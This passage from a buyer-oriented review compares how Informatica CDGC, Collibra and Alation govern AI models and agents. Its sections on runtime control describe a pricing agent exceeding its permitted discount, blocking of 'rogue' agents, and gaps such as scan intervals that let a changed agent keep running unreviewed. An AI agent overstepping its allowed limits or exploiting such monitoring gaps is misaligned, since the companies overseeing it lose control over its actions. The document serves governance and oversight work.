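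No independent study appears to have tested CDGC, or any other commercial catalog, against Article 10. The closest research covers related problems. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) draws on discussions with practitioners about the difficulty of showing that training data meets EU rules. *TechOps* (2025) offers documentation templates for data sets that cover accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness and fairness. A buyer could use such a template as a checklist for a CDGC entry. Ordinary data quality rules can at least partly test the first four qualities, but testing fairness requires comparing groups.

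Even a complete entry might not let an outsider confirm that the data is good. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that fully validating training data often takes more access than current policy requires companies to give. An inspector who saw only the insurer's score of 97.5 percent couldn't tell that the missing values were all in the south. To see that, the inspector would need the failed rows or a score for each region.

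## Comparison with Collibra and Alation, and reports from analysts and users

Collibra and Alation have also extended their data catalogs to AI models and agents. Collibra scans the most AI platforms of the three and has gone furthest toward supervising agents while they work, though the controls that could stop an agent are still in preview. Alation focuses most on matching AI systems to laws and standards. CDGC stands out for its link to MuleSoft, which lets a company trace an agent's output back to the data the agent read.

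| | CDGC | Collibra | Alation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI entries | Projects, AI systems, models, scanned agents (Dec 2026) | Use cases, projects, agents, models, deployments (Dec 2026) | Use cases, models, agents (Sep 2026) |
| Platforms scanned | Databricks, Google, Azure Machine Learning (Apr 2026) | Eleven, including those three, Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI and Anthropic (Dec 2026) | Seven, including Amazon Bedrock, Azure AI Foundry and Snowflake Cortex (Sep 2026) |
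| Link from model to training data | Imported or entered by hand (Dec 2026) | Imported from seven of the eleven platforms (Dec 2026) | Lineage to upstream data (May 2026) |
| Risk and legal material | Approval workflows, custom fields (Apr 2026) | Assessment templates, including one for the AIUC-1 standard (May 2026) | Six built-in frameworks, including the EU AI Act (Sep 2026) |
| Data quality | Profiling, scheduled rules (Nov 2025) | Monitoring, rules suggested by AI (Jul 2026) | Profiling, custom SQL checks (Oct 2026) |
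| While the AI is running | Other Salesforce products can restrict or block agents (Aug 2026) | Scores for agents; controls that stop them in preview (Oct 2026) | Approval lapses after a change (Sep 2026) |

Most dates are those of a release or announcement. "Dec 2026" marks undated help pages that were current that month.

### Collibra's use cases and training data

Collibra organizes its records around the AI use case, which is one application of AI to a business problem. Collibra's *AI Governance operating model* connects each use case to the project that develops it and to the agents and deployed models it uses. A deployed model is a particular trained model in the company's production environment. Collibra has since renamed some of these entries, and its *AI Governance asset pages* now refers to an "AI Base Model" and its versions.

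A model in Collibra can be "trained by" one data set and "infer from" another. A company can use "infer from" to record the documents that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, which don't fit any of CDGC's labels for data sets.

The use case also has fields for ethical, privacy and intellectual property risks, the degree of automation, and the dates of legal approval and renewal. CDGC's predefined fields for models mostly concern purpose, data and performance, so its customers would probably have to add fields like these themselves. Collibra's fields for a deployed model include accuracy and mean absolute error. Like CDGC's, they don't include a predefined score for how differently a model treats groups of people.

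In Collibra, people supply most of the details about models and use cases by filling in assessment forms. When someone approves an assessment, Collibra copies some of the answers to the asset page, where they may overwrite manual edits. Creating an entry with the general "Create" button doesn't start an assessment, so a company can end up with an unreviewed entry in Collibra, much as it can in CDGC.

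Collibra's *About integrating AI models and agents* explains that the product shows the links each platform provides between a model and its training data, and doesn't compute lineage itself. It can import these links from seven of the eleven supported platforms, though only for fine-tuned models on Amazon Bedrock and Azure AI Foundry.

On Databricks, Collibra links a model version to the tables that its developers used as data set inputs in the MLflow training run. If the developers of the sales forecast never logged the sales table as an input, Collibra presumably shows no link. If they logged a notebook, Collibra links the model to the notebook, and someone has to read the notebook's code to find the table. Informatica documents more detailed lineage for Databricks, down to columns, but doesn't make clear whether that lineage extends to the model.

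Neither vendor documents a link from training data to models on Azure Machine Learning. Collibra also has no such links for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which hold those records themselves. Collibra can still scan for rented models, which is useful because a company that uses CDGC would have to enter them by hand or in bulk.

Collibra can also link deployed models on five platforms to their output. On Google's platform, the link goes to the table that logs requests and responses. If a customer complains about a particular answer, that table is a better place to start investigating than the training data.

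### Alation's approvals by use case

Alation announced its AI governance product on 11 May, and the product appeared in the release notes on 23 September (Alation, 2026). The app is off by default and available only to cloud customers on consumption-based pricing (Alation, 2026).

The owner of a use case first links it to the relevant models, agents and data, and chooses a risk level. The software then suggests which laws and standards apply. Once the owner confirms them, each requirement becomes a piece of evidence to collect. According to Alation, an approval can't close until all the evidence is attached.

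Approvals apply to the use case, so the same model can have different statuses in different use cases. For example, a company might use one language model to write product descriptions and to screen job applicants. The first use might need only a standard review, while the second is likely to be high-risk under the EU AI Act and would go to the legal department and the head of information security. The design is sensible because the law also attaches many of its duties to the use. Its weakness is that the owner chooses the risk level, and an owner who sets it too low may get fewer suggestions and a lighter review.

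The built-in frameworks are the EU AI Act, the EU's privacy law GDPR, NIST's risk framework, ISO/IEC 42001, and rules from the Australian and Canadian financial regulators. Customers can add their own. These checklists save work, but someone still has to judge the quality of the evidence.

Alation's most useful feature may be automatic re-review. If evidence expires, or if a model's version, an agent's tools or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) changes, the existing approval lapses and the entry goes back to reviewers. CDGC relies on people to recheck an entry when a new model version appears. But Alation also depends on scans, so if a customer scans once a week and a developer changes a prompt just after a scan, the agent can run for almost a week before anyone learns that the approval is out of date.

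Alation's marketing includes Databricks and Google Cloud in its coverage, but neither is among the seven sources in the release notes. Databricks models might come in through MLflow, which is one of the seven. A customer that builds models on Google's platform should ask for a demonstration.

Alation makes its case with the slogan "Other tools govern the model. Alation governs the use." It argues that AI-only tools can show a model's version and accuracy but not where its data came from or whether the data was sound. That criticism is fair for some specialist tools, but it poorly describes Collibra and CDGC, Alation's two main rivals here. Collibra has use cases, CDGC has AI System assets, and both products connect models to a data catalog.

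Alation's *What Is an AI Model Registry?* (2026) goes further and treats AI governance and data governance as "the same discipline". This is close to Informatica's description of AI governance as "just another use case" for the catalog. Both views have the same problem, because sound data doesn't guarantee a fair model.

All three vendors also offer data quality tools. Alation feeds quality scores into its model records and checks during approval whether the data is certified (Alation, 2026). Its custom checks use SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and can apply a filter, so the insurer could test its southern customers separately and might catch the missing claims histories. In September, Alation fixed a bug that let some administrators edit or delete any quality check, regardless of the permissions the customer had set. According to Collibra's *Product innovations*, users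 can now ask a chatbot to turn a policy or business rule into a quality check.

### Runtime control

Felix Van de Maele, Collibra's chief executive, thinks records and approvals are no longer enough, because agents increasingly act without the people whose judgment companies used to rely on. In an interview reported by Gayton (2026) in *Collibra brings runtime governance to enterprise AI agents*, he said governance has therefore moved "from documentation, design time [and] policy setting to runtime".

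Some of Collibra's runtime products only measure what agents do. Collibra launched its AI Command Center in May 2026 to show companies which agents they have, who owns them and how they behave. It has since added scores based on pass and fail results from Databricks, Amazon Bedrock, Azure AI Foundry and Google's platform. Coverage varies, and on Databricks, for example, only two kinds of agent have these results.

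The meaning of a pass rate also depends on how much of the agent's work the platform tested. If an agent gives 1,000 answers and the platform assesses 100, of which 95 pass, the pass rate is 95 percent, but the other 900 answers remain unassessed. Collibra also tracks gaps in coverage, which a user should read alongside the pass rate.

Guardian Agents are meant to intervene when an agent's actions violate an Agent Contract, a file that Collibra generates from a company's policies, definitions and compliance documents. For example, a contract might forbid a pricing agent from offering discounts above 20 percent without approval. If the agent tried to offer 30 percent, the Guardian Agent could report the attempt, stop it or alert a person.

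Both features entered preview in October 2026, so it's too early to say how reliably they work. Much will depend on the contracts, because if the company's policy requires only "reasonable" discounts, the software has to infer what that means. The company will probably soon turn off a Guardian Agent that blocks too many legitimate discounts.

Gayton lists two other products under runtime governance, but neither seems to supervise agents in this way. Live Map, which Collibra marks as "coming soon", organizes documents so that agents can find information in them. Maestro, due for general release in November 2026, lets employees build agents that do governance work.

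Van de Maele is right that a catalog entry can't stop an agent. But "moved from documentation" overstates the change, since Agent Contracts are built from documentation. The argument also doesn't apply equally to every AI system. With the sales forecast, for example, planners still read the numbers before they order stock.

Informatica focuses more on tracing what agents do than on stopping them. If a pricing agent offers an absurd discount, the Agent Fabric Context Catalog can help explain why, but only after the agent has made the offer. That explanation could help prevent the next mistake, and blocking the offer would not provide it.

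Salesforce, which owns Informatica, sells runtime controls in other products. MuleSoft can block a rogue agent's requests to its models. Salesforce's *Data Governance for the Agentic Era* also describes MuleSoft as the product that protects personal information, while Data 360 limits which records and fields an agent can see. A customer that owns these products along with CDGC may be able to control its agents about as well as a Collibra customer, at least until Guardian Agents leave preview, but CDGC alone doesn't provide that much control.

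Ikonnikov of Info-Tech Research Group criticizes Informatica on this point, writing in *Informatica Introduces AI Agents but Does Not Become an Agentic AI Platform* that the company needs a way to track agents' behavior against policies and intervene when necessary. The article is undated but refers to an upcoming Informatica conference, so it may predate the Context Catalog. The Context Catalog would still address only part of the criticism.

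Alation is also weaker here. In July 2026 it launched a broader platform for AI, the Alation Intelligence Operating System. *Alation launches AI operating system for enterprise trust* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the company's view that agents go wrong because of stale data, outdated business context or drift in the agent itself. Automatic re-review addresses some of that drift by catching changes to prompts and tools. But the release notes describe only the loss of an approval, so the agent would presumably keep running.

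### What Salesforce's ownership may change

Collibra and Alation are independent, whereas Informatica is owned by Salesforce, which competes with several of the companies whose systems CDGC scans. A customer that runs mostly on Microsoft or Amazon might reasonably worry that Salesforce will put its own platform first.

Salesforce has so far shown little sign of withdrawing support. Within eight days in May 2026, it announced closer work between Informatica and each of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At Microsoft's Ignite conference in November, Informatica announced the integrations that クラウド Watch reported. This fits Informatica's promise to remain the "Switzerland" of data management.

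The more realistic risk is that CDGC will keep supporting other platforms but work best with Salesforce's. This is already true of agent lineage, which is more reliable for APIs that run on MuleSoft. Amazon customers may notice it too. Collibra and Alation both scan Amazon Bedrock and SageMaker for models, but neither service is among the three model platforms in Informatica's documentation for CDGC. MuleSoft can find agents on Amazon, but customers would have to use another Salesforce product. The missing scans don't prove favoritism, since Informatica may not have built them yet.

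Salesforce's catalogs also overlap with CDGC. Martech Notes' *Salesforce Launches Catalog To Ground Agents In Org Metadata* (11 November 2026) reported a new catalog for agents. An "org" is one customer's Salesforce setup, so the new catalog seems to have a narrower scope than CDGC, which covers data in many vendors' systems. The two could complement each other, with Salesforce's catalog describing the customer's Salesforce objects and CDGC describing the rest of its data. But a company could also end up with two definitions of "active customer" and an agent that reads the wrong one. Before buying, a Salesforce customer should ask whether the catalogs share entries and which catalog takes priority when entries conflict.

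Collibra and Alation are independent, but they have commercial interests of their own. Alation sells a tool for building agents, and Collibra is a launch partner for Databricks' agent products. Either company could also be bought, as Informatica was.

### What analysts have rated

Gartner's Magic Quadrant and Forrester's Wave, the best-known ratings of business software, compare vendors' products and strategies and rank the top group as "Leaders". Collibra advertises that it has been a Leader five times in the Wave and twice in the Magic Quadrant, including once in Gartner's 2025 quadrant for data and analytics governance. That quadrant mainly covers data governance and predates the AI Command Center, so it is little evidence of how well Collibra governs agents.

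More recent ratings of AI governance may not cover the same companies. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), from a little-known publisher, contains 23 comparative assessments and covers 46 vendors and product families. It lists Collibra and Salesforce but not Informatica or Alation, so it isn't enough for choosing between the three catalogs.

In October 2025, Stewart Bond of the research firm IDC called Informatica's new agents and tools "a major step forward", while the consultant Donald Farmer considered much of the release "catch-up", according to TechTarget's *Informatica launches agents, adds new AI development tools* (2025). The release was more about data management and building agents than about the AI records in CDGC.

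Bond thought Alation's product was partly catching up, too. In TechTarget's *Alation intros AI governance suite to ensure compliance*, Bond singled out how the product routes approvals according to the applicable law, but wanted a risk score that would monitor model drift. Michael Ni of Constellation Research said that Alation was still missing "the runtime layer". GT Volpe, Alation's head of product management, said the company planned to govern agents in production as well.

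These analysts commented on announcements, and none reported testing the products, but their criticisms agree with the vendors' documentation. The three companies are copying one another's features so quickly that a buyer should check whether a feature is still missing before ruling a product out.

### What customers report

There is little customer evidence for any of the three products, especially on AI governance. Farmer said that Informatica users were "impatient for their AI", which suggests demand but doesn't show whether they were satisfied. Reviews on sites such as Gartner Peer Insights and G2 can reveal everyday problems, but vendors may invite their own customers to write reviews, so the reviewers aren't a random sample. Overall star ratings also combine opinions of the new AI features with opinions formed over years of using the older catalog.

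The named customers don't offer measured results either. At the product's launch, Collibra quoted Robin Sinclair of the engineering company Weir Group, who expected the AI Command Center to help Weir use agents with confidence. More than 40 companies took part in the private preview. Collibra takes this as confirmation that the product is needed, but gives no figures for errors caught or time saved.

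Alation promotes the BBC's use of its software to build an agent that grades metadata, but this uses AI in a catalog rather than governing AI models. Alation also set a target of producing an approved model record in under two hours, instead of days or weeks. This is easy to measure, so a buyer could ask Alation for customers' actual times.

Surveys show why the vendors expect demand for AI governance. In a Collibra and Harris Poll survey, 91 percent of technology decision makers said their organizations were developing or rolling out AI agents, but only 48 percent had established policies to oversee them. Collibra's announcement doesn't give the number of respondents. Salesforce's figure that 76 percent of data leaders think governance has lagged behind AI probably comes from an Informatica survey. Collibra and Informatica both sell products meant to address the problem their surveys describe.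 The answers may still be honest, but they aren't evidence that the products work.

Alation cites a Gartner finding that organizations with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance as those without. But companies that take governance seriously are more likely to buy such a platform, and they might have done well without it. The finding also covers platforms in general, not these three products specifically.

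Nobody appears to have published a controlled or independent test of CDGC, Collibra and Alation. A buyer could run a small trial by choosing a model whose training tables it already knows, scanning the model with each product and counting how many of those tables each one finds. The buyer could then change the model's version or an agent's prompt without telling the reviewers, and time how long each product takes to detect the change.
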